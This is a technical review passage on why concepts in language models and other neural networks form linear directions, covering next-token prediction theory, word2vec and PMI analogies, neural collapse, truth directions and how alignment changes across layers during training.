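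Other idealizations remain in the simulations. A context that fixes a concept's value still rules out the other value completely. Each context's embedding is a separate entry in a table, whereas a transformer computes embeddings from the words, with weights that all contexts share. In a transformer, an update for one context therefore changes the embeddings of others, which the theorems don't account for.

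Jiang and colleagues also tested a transformer, LLaMA-2. For four pairs of languages, such as French and Spanish, they sampled 150 translated passages, averaged the differences between their context embeddings and compared the result with unembedding differences for 27 concepts. The French–Spanish context difference aligned better with the French–Spanish unembedding difference than with those for unrelated concepts. But any competent model should show some alignment, regardless of how it was trained. A French context raises the odds of French words over Spanish ones, so by the log-odds identity the inner product of the two differences must be positive.

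A second test used sentence pairs from the Winograd Schema, such as two in which a truck passed a bus because it was going "so fast" or "so slow". The cosine between the difference in the contexts' vectors and the difference in the distinguishing words' vectors averaged 0.042 for matching pairs and 0.011 for non-matching ones. This fits the predicted tendency, but a cosine of 0.042 is an angle of almost 88 degrees, far from the theorem's limit of zero degrees. Jiang and colleagues attribute the weak alignment to the complexity of language and to abstract concepts that may need more than one dimension.

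### Possible and impossible next tokens

*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) gives a more general account that needs no list of concepts. It starts from how often each token follows each distinct context in the training set. After "She is excellent at her role as a", for example, "doctor" and "lawyer" may appear at different frequencies, while "run" never appears. The context embeddings stay fixed, and gradient descent trains the unembeddings.

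The loss can approach its minimum if the data meet two conditions. Under the first, compatibility, some set of unembeddings reproduces the observed log-odds of every two tokens that follow the same context. Under the second, separability, some set gives all the tokens that follow a context equal scores and puts every other token at least 1 below them. Thrampoulidis proves that the matrix of unembeddings then approaches

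W* + R · Wᵐᵐ,

where R grows without limit. The fixed part W* matches the log-odds of possible tokens. Wᵐᵐ is the smallest matrix that satisfies the separability condition, and it pushes impossible tokens away. Log-odds matching and the maximum-margin bias are thus two parts of one solution, with the second dominating in the end.

The division shows a limit of the mechanism that Jiang and colleagues propose. The maximum-margin bias has no effect on the difference between two words that can follow exactly the same contexts. Swapping their rows in Wᵐᵐ gives an equally small solution, and the smallest solution is unique, so the two rows must be equal. The difference between the words then comes entirely from W*. In real language, "man" and "woman" can both follow almost any context, even where one is very unlikely. For such pairs, only the log-odds can make the difference parallel to the differences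 between other pairs.

Both conditions hold if there are more dimensions than distinct contexts and the context embeddings are linearly independent. Language models have vastly more contexts than dimensions, so the conditions would have to be checked in each case. In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) remove the restriction on the number of contexts by letting every context embedding vary freely, but they assume at least as many dimensions as tokens. They penalize the size of the vectors and study the solution as the penalty goes to zero. The growing part again depends only on which tokens can follow which contexts. Contexts with the same set of possible next tokens therefore converge to the same direction, even if the frequencies of those tokens differ between contexts.

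They trained a four-layer transformer on simplified children's stories, with 104 tokens, 128 dimensions and about 400 distinct contexts, until the loss was within about 10⁻⁴ of its minimum. The similarities between its vectors closely resembled the prediction. Zhao and colleagues also offer a shortcut that needs no training: make a table with 1 where a token can follow a context and 0 elsewhere, then subtract each column's mean. The inner products between the rows approximate those between the unembeddings, up to scale. For contexts that each fix one concept, the table is:

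| Token | Male | Female | Royal | Common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | ½ | −½ | ½ | −½ |
| queen | −½ | ½ | ½ | −½ |
| man | ½ | −½ | −½ | ½ |
| woman | −½ | ½ | −½ | ½ |

King minus queen and man minus woman are both (1, −1, 0, 0), and the royalty difference, king minus man, is perpendicular to them. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) looks for latent concepts in the principal components of this kind of table, the directions in which its entries vary most. Here two components span the plane containing gender and royalty, but both concepts account for equal variation, so the components don't determine which axes in that plane are the concepts.

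### Long contexts and neural collapse

The same shortcut gives a different result if each context has only one possible next token. With four such contexts, the row for "king" is (¾, −¼, −¼, −¼), and each other row has its ¾ in a different column. King minus queen is (1, −1, 0, 0) and man minus woman is (0, 0, 1, −1), so the two differences are perpendicular. The four tokens lie at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, so every pair of words is equally far apart.

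This pattern is called neural collapse, and Papyan and colleagues described it in image classifiers in 2020. When training continues until the loss is close to zero on balanced classes, all examples of a class converge to one point, and the points for different classes become equally far apart. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) argue that contexts in modern training usually have only one possible next token, because a long context almost never occurs twice. Thrampoulidis had earlier considered this an improbable extreme for language. If it is the usual case, a training corpus contains many next-token probabilities of exactly zero, but most come from contexts where every token except one is ruled out, and these carry no information about gender.

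Zhao and colleagues tested what happens to concepts under these conditions by training small transformers on 800 inputs, each with a unique identifier, a colour and a shape. Nothing in the loss related the eight labels, such as "red circle" and "red square", to one another. Early in training, inputs that shared a colour or a shape still had similar representations. After 10,000 passes through the data, this structure had weakened, and the representations had moved towards equal separation. Language models usually train on most of their data only once, so they may never reach this later stage, but Zhao and colleagues leave that question open.

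*Linguistic Collapse* (2024) reports that measures of neural collapse increased with size and training across hundreds of language models. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) measured 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families and found that collapse was far from complete. In 13 of them, 79–91% of the variance in representations lay between contexts followed by the same token, and in the other, 69% did. Full collapse would leave no such variance. Abrahao argues that more training would not remove it, because a model needs it to choose between similar tokens according to context, and proves a lower bound for categories of two tokens.

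In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, the geometry set by the labels was generally strongest near the output, while similarities in colour and shape could remain visible in earlier layers. The maximum-margin theorems don't describe those earlier layers, because they treat the context embeddings as fixed or freely adjustable vectors and leave out the computation that produces them.

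## How word co-occurrence produces linear structure

The maximum-margin theorems depend on which tokens can never follow a context. In natural text, however, most of the information about gender or royalty is in how often words occur together. Older work on word embeddings shows how these frequencies can produce parallel differences between word vectors. A word embedding gives each word a single vector, whatever the surrounding text, so a theory of word embeddings doesn't have to explain hidden layers.

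### What word2vec learns

Word2vec, a program Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, slides a window over a corpus and collects pairs of words that occur near each other. In its most popular version, each word has a vector w, used when it is at the centre of the window, and a vector c, used when it is a neighbour (a "context word"). For every observed pair, the program also pairs the central word with k context words drawn at random. Training pushes σ(w · c) towards 1 for observed pairs and towards 0 for random ones.

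Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which inner products minimize this loss. Suppose a pair occurs n times in the corpus and the random draws produce it m times on average. With x = w · c, the pair contributes

−n log σ(x) − m log σ(−x)

to the loss, which is smallest when σ(x) = n/(n + m), or x = log(n/m). If the corpus has N pairs in total, then n = N · P(w, c). The random draws follow the words' overall frequencies, so m = kN · P(w)P(c). Therefore

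w · c = log [P(w, c) / (P(w)P(c))] − log k.

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. It is zero if they occur together as often as expected by chance, positive if more often and negative if less often. Training thus factorizes a table of PMIs, shifted by a constant, without computing the table.

The derivation assumes that every inner product can take its best value independently of the others, which can require about as many dimensions as there are words. Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia vocabulary had 189,533 words, while word vectors usually have a few hundred dimensions. With so few dimensions, the inner products can't all reach their best values, and the loss gives more weight to errors on frequent pairs. Pairs that never occur together have a PMI of minus infinity, which no inner product of finite vectors can equal.

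### Analogies from equal ratios

The following invented counts show how a PMI table can contain an analogy. Each row describes 100 neighbours of one word.

| | he | she | crown | street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| queen | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| man | 20 | 5 | 5 | 70 |
| woman | 5 | 20 | 5 | 70 |

"He" is four times as common near "king" as near "queen", and four times as common near "man" as near "woman". For "she" the ratios are reversed, and the other two context words are equally common near both words in each pair. The PMI of "king" with a context word c minus that of "queen" is log [P(c | king) / P(c | queen)], because P(c) cancels. The rows for "king" and "queen" in the PMI table therefore differ by (log 4, −log 4, 0, 0), and so do those for "man" and "woman". The raw counts differ by (30, −30, 0, 0) for the first pair and (15, −15, 0, 0) for the second, but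 the PMI differences are equal because the logarithm turns equal ratios into equal differences.

If the inner products match the PMIs and the context vectors span the whole space, then king − man + woman = queen. The argument is the same as for the log-odds at the output layer, with single neighbouring words in place of whole contexts. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Karkada et al., 2025) points out that the argument does not establish how closely the ratios have to match or how many dimensions the vectors need.

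### A random walk through topics

*RAND-WALK* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2015) addresses the second question with a model of how text arises. A topic vector t of length 1 drifts slowly through d-dimensional space. At each step it produces word w with probability exp(t · v_w)/Z(t), where v_w is the word's vector and Z(t) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The main assumption is isotropy, meaning that the word vectors point in all directions about equally. Z(t) is then close to a constant Z for almost every topic.

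Because the topic hardly moves between neighbouring words, the probability of the pair w, w′ is roughly the average of exp(t · (v_w + v_w′))/Z² over all topics. For a random topic in many dimensions, the inner product in the exponent is close to a normal variable with mean zero and variance ‖v_w + v_w′‖²/d. The average of the exponential of such a variable is the exponential of half its variance. This gives

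log P(w, w′) ≈ ‖v_w + v_w′‖²/2d − 2 log Z

and

log P(w) ≈ ‖v_w‖²/2d − log Z.

Subtracting the second expression for both words from the first leaves

PMI(w, w′) ≈ v_w · v_w′ / d.

A few hundred dimensions can therefore approximately reproduce the PMIs of a large vocabulary, if the text really arose this way. Arora and colleagues note that the approximation error can be as large as the PMI itself, which could ruin an analogy, but they argue that isotropy in a low-dimensional space reduces the error.

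Korchinski and colleagues reject the isotropy assumption because it implies that the PMI table varies equally strongly along d independent patterns, whereas in Wikipedia data the strengths differ widely. The strongest patterns also correspond to recognizable meanings, which would be surprising if no direction were special.

### Word senses as sums

A follow-up paper, *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016), uses a similar random walk to study ambiguous words. By its first theorem, the same linear map takes every word's average context to that word's vector.

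Suppose that 80% of the occurrences of "bank" concern money and 20% concern rivers. The average context of "bank" is then 0.8 times the average context of the money sense plus 0.2 times that of the river sense. A linear map preserves weighted sums, so

v(bank) ≈ 0.8 v(bank, money) + 0.2 v(bank, river),

where the vectors on the right are those the two senses would have if the corpus spelled them differently. Arora and colleagues describe the senses as lying in "linear superposition" within the word's vector.

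This is an early analogue of superposition in neural networks, since a vocabulary has far more senses than its vectors have dimensions. But the weights 0.8 and 0.2 reflect how often writers use each sense, so they are the same in every sentence, whereas the features in a network's activations switch on and off with the input. The sparsity also has a different source, since it arises because most words have only a few senses.

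### One component at a time

The PMI derivation poorly describes what word2vec learns in a few hundred dimensions. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) compares 200-dimensional vectors for 10,000 words, trained on two billion tokens of Wikipedia. The word2vec vectors solved 68.0% of the problems in a standard analogy test. The best 200-dimensional least-squares approximation to the PMI table solved only 8.4%, because it uses most of its capacity to fit the very negative values of pairs that rarely occur together.

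Karkada and colleagues simplify word2vec until they can solve it exactly. They replace the loss with a polynomial that approximates it near zero, give each word one vector instead of two, and weight the pairs so that errors on all of them count equally. Apart from constants, the loss is then the sum over all pairs of words of (wᵢ · wⱼ − Mᵢⱼ)², with

Mᵢⱼ = 2 (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / (P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)).

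For a pair of words that occurs together four times as often as chance predicts, M is 1.2 and the PMI is 1.39. For a pair that never occurs together, M is −2 and the PMI is minus infinity. M keeps most of the information in the PMI without its extreme values.

Any symmetric table like M is a sum of components, each consisting of a pattern over the vocabulary (an eigenvector) and a strength λ (its eigenvalue). When training starts from tiny random vectors, the components grow separately, each along an S-shaped curve. A component whose initial size is s reaches half its final size at time

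(1/λ) log(λ/s).

With s = 0.0001, a component of strength 4 takes 2.6 units of time and one of strength 1 takes 9.2, so the vectors acquire the components one after another, strongest first. Stopping training early or using fewer dimensions keeps only the strongest components. Karkada and colleagues prove this for starting vectors already aligned with the components. Their extension to random starting vectors discards small terms and isn't yet fully rigorous.

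The simplified model solved 65.1% of the analogies, and a direct factorization of M, without gradient descent, solved 66.3%. The linear structure must therefore be present in the co-occurrence statistics. Gradient descent determines the order in which the vectors acquire it and, if training stops early, how much they acquire.

The components are not the same as concept directions. In Wikipedia text, the first three corresponded to biography, government and geography. Differences such as the one between "went" and "going" were spread over a handful of components, with noise from many others. As Karkada and colleagues added components, the direction shared by such pairs first stood out more from the noise, then less.

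### Why analogies survive noise and missing data

Korchinski and colleagues explain where equal ratios could come from. In their model, a word is a list of d attributes, such as male or female and royal or common, each coded as +1 or −1. Every attribute affects co-occurrence independently. In the simplest case, attribute k multiplies the probability that two words occur together by 1 + sₖ if they agree on it and by 1 − sₖ if they don't. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

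PMI(i, j) = constant + Σₖ γₖ aₖ(i) aₖ(j), with γₖ = ½ log [(1 + sₖ)/(1 − sₖ)],

where aₖ(i) is the value of attribute k for word i. Vectors with the coordinates √γₖ aₖ(i) reproduce the whole table apart from the constant. Changing a word's gender always changes the same coordinate by the same amount, so every analogy holds exactly.

Without the logarithm, the table also has components for products of attributes, such as gender times royalty. These components break the parallelograms once the vectors have enough dimensions to include them. On Wikipedia data, tables of logarithms also gave better analogies than tables of raw ratios.

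The model also explains why imperfect data do little harm. With d attributes there are 2ᵈ possible words, and each attribute affects every entry of the PMI table in a consistent pattern, so the strength of its component grows in proportion to 2ᵈ. Independent random errors partly cancel, so their strongest component grows only in proportion to the square root of 2ᵈ. For 12 attributes, these factors are 4,096 and 64. Korchinski and colleagues simulated the 12-attribute case, keeping only 15% of the possible words, which removes over 97% of the table, and adding noise to the remaining entries. Analogies still worked very well once the vectors had at least 12 dimensions.

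In 2020, Chiang and colleagues removed all direct co-occurrences of pairs such as "king" and "queen" from the training data and found that the analogies persisted. In the model, this deletes one entry from each word's row of the table, so the gender of "king" still shows in its co-occurrences with all the other words. Korchinski and colleagues repeated the deletion on Wikipedia data and found that accuracy hardly fell.

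The crucial premise is that attributes act independently. If they did so exactly, the ratios would be equal by construction, but Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous words and hierarchies of attributes violate the premise. Other patterns of co-occurrence lead to other shapes. For example, co-occurrence among the months might depend only on their distance around the yearly cycle, in which case the strongest components could place them on a circle. The model also doesn't support the other two assumptions. Its vectors need a dimension for every attribute, so there is no superposition, and every word has a nonzero value for every attribute, so there is no sparsity.

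### Frequent and rare relations

Real word vectors support some analogies much better than others. GloVe's accuracy on analogies fell from 75% to under 30% when Gladkova and colleagues tested it in 2016 on BATS, a larger benchmark. Lee and colleagues cite this drop as a warning. A test of mostly countries, capitals and plurals can thus make linear structure look more general than it is.

Frequency may explain part of the difference. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) argues that rare pairs have noisier statistics. It reports an accuracy of 95.4% for countries and capitals, whose median pair occurred about 3,400 times in Wikipedia, but only 9.2% for countries and currencies, whose median pair occurred 19 times. However, the deletion experiments suggest that a pair's own low count can't fully explain the lower accuracy. Rare pairs may also contain rarer words, whose co-occurrences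 with all other words are noisy.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for a similar pattern in transformers. They used OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J, three language models with public training data, and 24 factual relations, such as which instrument a musician plays. For the OLMo models, they counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same training sequence. They then tested whether one linear map per relation,

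o ≈ Ws + b,

takes the subject's vector s in a middle layer to the vector o from which the model predicts the object. They estimated W from the average derivative of o with respect to s in eight examples. Their main measure, causality, is how often an edit to s based on this map makes the model give another subject's answer, for example that Miles Davis plays the guitar.

This is a looser kind of linearity than an analogy requires. In an analogy, the difference between the subject and object vectors is constant, which is the special case where W is the identity matrix. A general W can also rotate and stretch the subject's vector.

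In the OLMo models, causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of co-occurrences of subject and object, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject and 0.59 for that of the object. Average causality exceeded 0.9 above these approximate thresholds:

| Model | Average co-occurrences per pair |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,000 |

Merullo and colleagues checked the OLMo models at eight stages of training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Relations above the threshold usually had a good linear map even at the earliest stage, so the number of exposures seems to matter more than the length of training. Some relations below the threshold were linear too, but the relation between stars and constellations was not. Its pairs occurred together only about 21 times on average, and its causality was 44%. OLMo-7B still answered 84% of the questions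 about it correctly when given five examples, so a model can recall facts without a good linear map of this kind.

The evidence is correlational. Merullo and colleagues didn't change the training data, and frequent relations may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as how consistently texts express them. Frequent facts are also easier to recall, and recall was correlated with causality (0.74). But linearity seems to provide information about frequency that recall does not. A statistical model fitted to OLMo-7B predicted how often objects occurred in GPT-J's training data. Its predictions were within a factor of ten in 65% of cases when it used measures of linearity, and in 42% when it used only the probabilities of correct answers. A causal test would add or delete sentences and retrain the model. The deletion experiments did something similar for word vectors, where direct co-occurrence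 was unnecessary.

### How a truth direction can form

Probes often find a direction that separates true statements from false ones, although the training loss has no term for truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that the direction forms because true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. A model that detects a false statement can therefore better predict the text that follows.

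Their evidence from natural text is limited. In 2,913 news articles, 2.1% of the labelled events were marked "certainly false", and two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as they would if the labels were independent. But the label means that the article presents the event as not having happened, not that the author made a false claim.

To study the mechanism, Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model can predict the last token better if it infers from the first pair whether the attributes are correct. If there are many attributes, this lowers the loss by up to 1 bit per sequence when ρ = 0.5, but only about 0.08 bits when ρ = 0.99.

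In the simplest version, a single attention layer averages contributions from the first subject and its attribute. Training makes these contributions nearly cancel when the attribute is correct, so false statements produce longer vectors. A normalization step then rescales every vector to the same length, which makes truth linearly decodable.

For example, suppose the rest of the vector contributes 1 along a fixed direction, and each false statement adds a vector of length √3 at right angles to it. These added vectors point in many directions and average to zero. Before normalization, the coordinate along the fixed direction is 1 for every statement, and the true statements sit in the middle of the false ones, so no linear probe can separate them. After normalization, this coordinate is still 1 for true statements but ½ for false ones, so a threshold of ¾ separates them. Ravfogel and colleagues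 prove the corresponding result for their simplified model. In a trained one-layer model, probes likewise did no better than chance before normalization and succeeded after it.

With ρ = 0.99, this model memorized the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches, but the truth direction appeared only after about 7,500. It still appeared at ρ = 0.999, but not at ρ = 1, where there are no false statements to detect. Changing the data removed the direction, which is a kind of causal evidence that the study of factual relations lacks. But this evidence comes from very small models and an artificial language. The simplified model with fixed attention did form a truth direction at ρ = 1, so the result also depends on the architecture.

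Ravfogel and colleagues obtained similar results with transformers of up to nine layers trained on English sentences, but they used one relation at a time and always paired true sentences with other true sentences. They also tested Llama-3-8B, a language model trained on ordinary text. The correct answer to a question was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the average activations for true and false statements tended to make the correct answer more likely again. This shows that the direction affects the model's answers, but not that it formed through co-occurrence. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one of several that could produce a truth direction.

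## How linear directions develop during training and across layers

The theorems about softmax and gradient descent describe vectors at the output layer, and word-vector models have no hidden layers. Yet probes and steering usually work best in a network's inner layers. Lee and colleagues cite studies of sentiment and toxicity in which both methods worked best in the middle layers and less well in later ones, and a study of places and dates in which probes stopped improving about halfway through the network. The nonlinear codes in their survey came most often from the last layer. They list this mismatch between proofs and experiments as an open problem.

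### The argument from linear reading

Elhage and colleagues argue informally that a neuron can read a linear code with a single weighted sum, and this argument applies to every layer. Henighan and Olah suggested in 2023 that networks may therefore tend to learn codes from which information can be retrieved with little computation. Lee and colleagues call this idea largely speculative.

The argument isn't a proof, because the loss doesn't charge a network for the neurons it uses, and some nonlinear codes are cheap to read too. Suppose a property is present when an activation h is 0 and absent when h is −1 or 1. No weighted sum and threshold can separate these cases, but three ReLU neurons in the next layer can, since

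ReLU(h + 1) − 2 ReLU(h) + ReLU(h − 1)

is 1 at h = 0 and 0 at h = ±1. A network with neurons to spare loses nothing by using this code. The argument also applies only to properties that later layers use, and it requires only that a weighted sum can read them. The code (x, x²) meets that requirement, although x has no fixed concept direction in it. A proof would have to show that training reaches codes with such directions.

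### A network with two concepts

*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) solves the whole course of training for a simple network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear functions. The inputs describe objects that are square or circular and red or blue, with equally many of each combination. The network multiplies an input by a matrix to get a hidden vector, then multiplies this by a second matrix, the readout, to get its output. Training minimizes the squared error between the output and a target vector, plus a penalty on the squared size of the readout.

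If shape has a single concept direction, the average hidden vector for squares minus the average for circles should point the same way among red objects as among blue ones. The cosine α between these two differences measures their alignment. It is 1 if they are parallel, the condition Jiang and colleagues derived at the output layer in the limit of long training.

Alignment determines how well a probe transfers. Suppose a researcher fits a shape probe to red objects and applies it to blue ones, with the threshold halfway between the blue averages. If the probe's scores are roughly normally distributed, its error rate is about

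Φ(−αD/2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and D is the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle, divided by the spread of the blue scores. For D = 4, the error rate is 2% at α = 1, 16% at α = 0.5 and 50% at α = 0.

Now let s be 1 for squares and −1 for circles, and let c be 1 for red and −1 for blue. The average hidden vector of any combination can be written as

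m + s·p + c·q + sc·r

for some vectors m, p, q and r. The difference between squares and circles is 2(p + r) among red objects and 2(p − r) among blue ones. The vector p is the signal, the part of the shape difference that doesn't depend on colour, and r is the interaction, the part that does. If p and r are perpendicular, then

α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), with ν = ‖r‖²/‖p‖².

The inputs and targets have ratios of the same kind, νx and νy. For example, the target vector (s, c, 0.2sc) has νy = 0.04.

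Two assumptions make the training equations solvable. The first is that the readout is always the best one for the current hidden vectors, as if it learned much faster than the first matrix. The second is a symmetry in which the four vectors m, p, q and r are mutually perpendicular in the inputs, in the targets and in the hidden layer at the start of training. If the vectors are perpendicular in the inputs, they are also approximately perpendicular in the hidden layer of a wide network with random starting weights. Under these assumptions, the signal and the interaction grow independently.

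### Where alignment ends up

Let λ be the strength of one of these components in the hidden layer, which is proportional to its squared length, and let b be the product of its strengths in the inputs and in the targets. With a penalty of unit strength, λ changes at the rate

dλ/dt = 2bλ/(1 + λ)².

While λ is small, the denominator is close to 1 and λ grows exponentially. Once λ is large, the readout already fits this component well and λ's growth rate falls to about 2b/λ, which gives λ ≈ 2√(bt). λ never stops growing, because a longer hidden vector allows a smaller readout and so a smaller penalty.

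Late in training, the interaction's strength divided by the signal's therefore approaches the square root of the ratio of their b values, which is √(νxνy). Substituting this for ν gives the final alignment:

α = (1 − √(νxνy))/(1 + √(νxνy)).

Suppose νx = 1, so the two shape differences are perpendicular in the inputs, and νy = 0.04, so their cosine in the targets is 0.92. The final alignment in the hidden layer is then 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67.

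Alignment becomes perfect if either the inputs or the targets have no interaction. Ordinary labels for shape and colour have none (νy = 0). But if the only target is whether shape and colour match, as in "red square or blue circle", the task consists entirely of the interaction, and the two shape differences end up pointing in opposite directions. Whether shape gets a concept direction therefore depends on what the network has to predict.

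For a network with L hidden layers, Yang and colleagues also assume that every layer amplifies a given component by the same factor. At the end of training, the ratio ν in layer ℓ is then

νx^(1 − ℓ/(L + 1)) · νy^(ℓ/(L + 1)).

Each layer thus multiplies ν by the same amount on the way from the inputs to the targets. With νx = 1, νy = 0.04 and five hidden layers, that factor is 0.58, and alignment increases as follows:

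| Inputs | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The last hidden layer reaches 0.87, compared with 0.67 in the network with one hidden layer. Depth helps here because the targets are more aligned than the inputs. If the targets were less aligned than the inputs, each additional layer would make the result worse.

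This extends the theory of linear directions to hidden layers, but it doesn't explain why probes and steering work best in the middle layers, because a quantity that moves steadily from its value in the inputs to its value in the targets can't peak in between. The experiments don't refute the theory either, because they measured probe accuracy and the effects of steering rather than α itself. Under the formula for probe transfer, accuracy also depends on D, which can peak in a different layer from α.

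### Why near-perfect alignment can last so long

The final value may be a poor guide to a network that stops training earlier. Take the same example with one hidden layer, and let b be 1 for the signal and 0.04 for the interaction. If both start with a strength of one millionth, the signal initially grows like exp(2t) and the interaction only like exp(0.08t). Solving the equation for each gives:

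| Time | Signal strength | Interaction strength | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0004 | 0.0000013 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 17 | 0.003 | 0.9997 |
| 1,000 | 61 | 9.5 | 0.73 |
| Limit | | | 0.67 |

Alignment passes 0.99 at about time 3 and stays above it until about time 148. During this period, the network has learned the signal but hardly any of the interaction. The interaction eventually catches up because the signal's growth slows from exponential to growth as the square root of time. Strong components also emerge long before weak ones in the word2vec-like model of Karkada and colleagues.

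Smaller starting strengths prolong this phase. If both strengths start at 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁶, alignment stays above 0.99 until about time 327. Yang and colleagues prove that the phase's duration grows in proportion to the logarithm of one over the starting strength, while the final alignment stays the same. A network that starts with very small weights could therefore look perfectly aligned throughout training. This is an extreme case of the rich regime, in which training changes the hidden representations substantially. In the lazy regime, where the starting weights are very large, alignment never rises much above its final value.

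The peak depends partly on the assumption about the readout. Yang and colleagues compared their simplified training with ordinary gradient descent, in which both matrices learn at the same rate and the readout starts at zero. They found that the alignment curves differed early in training, when the simplified version peaked, but became close later, and concluded that the assumption describes only the later dynamics well.

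### What a nonlinearity does to alignment

Real networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron, and this can make the effect of one concept depend on another. Suppose four neurons receive the inputs s + c, s − c, −s + c and −s − c. Squares minus circles is then (2, 2, −2, −2) for both colours, so α = 1. After a ReLU, each neuron responds to only one combination:

| Object | Activations after the ReLU |
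|---|---|
| Red square | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| Blue square | (0, 2, 0, 0) |
| Red circle | (0, 0, 2, 0) |
| Blue circle | (0, 0, 0, 2) |

Subtracting circles from squares now gives (2, 0, −2, 0) for red objects and (0, 2, 0, −2) for blue ones. These vectors are perpendicular, so α has fallen from 1 to 0. A probe fitted to red objects alone gives every blue object a score of zero. But the direction (1, 1, −1, −1) still separates squares from circles in both colours, so a probe fitted to all four combinations works perfectly. The next layer can also use that direction to restore the alignment.

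Yang and colleagues prove a general version for very wide layers whose inputs follow a normal distribution. At any moment in training, the alignment after the nonlinearity equals the alignment before it times a factor between 0 and 1. The theorem covers ReLU, its "leaky" variants, which shrink negative values instead of removing them, and erf, a smooth S-shaped function. If shape and colour are equally strong and there is no interaction, their formula gives an alignment of about 0.47 after a ReLU, higher than in the four-neuron example because many neurons in a wide layer respond mostly to one concept. For erf, the same case gives 1 because the function's symmetry around zero prevents a loss. Erf still weakens alignment when some interaction is already present.

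The nonlinearity also changes what the network learns. Erf networks end up close to the linear law. In ReLU networks, the final alignment depends less on the targets and more on the inputs. For example, when the targets have no interaction, a linear network always ends at α = 1. If shape and colour are equally strong, a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer does so only when νx is at most 1. When νx is larger, the final alignment before the ReLU is lower and approaches −1 as νx grows without limit. This could explain why networks with tanh, another S-shaped function, often had more aligned representations than ReLU networks in a 2024 study by Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi.

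### Tests in trained networks

To test the theory outside its assumptions, Yang and colleagues trained small image-recognition networks on computer-generated pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres. The floor and wall colours and the objects' size and orientation also varied. In a convolutional network with ReLUs, alignment rose, fell and then levelled off well below 1. In small ResNets, which have connections that skip layers, the highest alignment during training was lower when the starting weights were larger. Final alignment rose as the number of blocks increased from two to eight, and it also rose from block to block within the deepest networks. The ResNet results are averaged over 20 training runs and the convolutional network's curve over five. The effects were in the directions the theory predicts, but the experimenters chose how much interaction the targets contained, so the experiments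 don't show what natural targets would produce.

They also tested the effect of nonlinearities in two pretrained models, Meta's vision model DINOv3 and Google's small language model Gemma 4 E2B. In one layer's feed-forward block, they replaced GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, with a linear function, then measured alignment in the residual stream just after that layer. In DINOv3, this improved or preserved the alignment of shape in all 24 layers. Without the change, alignment tended to increase from layer to layer.

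For Gemma 4, they used 18 pairs of languages, such as English and Spanish, with 80 pairs of translated words for each. They changed the last block and measured the average cosine between the word-pair differences in the final residual stream. Across the 18 pairs of languages:

| | Original model | Last GELU removed | Pairs of languages that improved or held steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average alignment | 0.207 | 0.242 | 18 of 18 |
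| Probe accuracy on new word pairs | 94.4% | 95.3% | 17 of 18 |

All 18 improved in alignment. The one drop in accuracy was for French and Spanish, from 85.0% to 83.8%.

The consistency across languages supports the claim that the nonlinearity weakens alignment, but the practical gain is small. The experiment also doesn't test how the directions formed, because it altered a finished model. The low average cosine means that the shared direction accounts for only about a fifth of the squared length of a typical word-pair difference, and the rest varies from word to word. Although the differences are far from parallel, a probe can still classify 94% of new words correctly because it combines evidence from 40 training pairs, whose individual variations partly cancel.

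### Training on several tasks

Neuroscientists study the same cosine because aligned directions would let an animal apply what it learned in one situation to another. Yang and colleagues analysed recordings of two areas of macaque visual cortex responding to pictures of boats, tables, fruits and animals. These categories combine two concepts, whether something is natural or artificial and whether it has limbs. For both concepts, alignment was about 0.68 higher in the inferior temporal cortex than in V4, an earlier stage of visual processing. This fits the prediction that alignment rises with depth, but the evidence comes from only one set of four categories.

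One explanation for such alignment is that brains and networks use the same representation for several tasks. Johnston and Fusi reported in 2023 that aligned representations emerge in networks trained on multiple tasks. Yang and colleagues say that Wang, Johnston and Fusi later proved that alignment in the last layer is perfect at every global minimum of the loss, for any number of concepts. The linear law also gives perfect alignment when the targets label each concept separately, because νy is then zero.

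*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) tests this in recurrent networks, which process their input step by step. The researchers fitted a linear decoder to the hidden layer using three of the four quadrants of the space of underlying variables, then tested it on the fourth. Across five networks, the decoder explained a median of 96% of the variance in the new quadrant, compared with 97% in the quadrants used for fitting. The gap shrank as the number of tasks increased. The result also held for correlated inputs and for tasks with curved boundaries between the answers.

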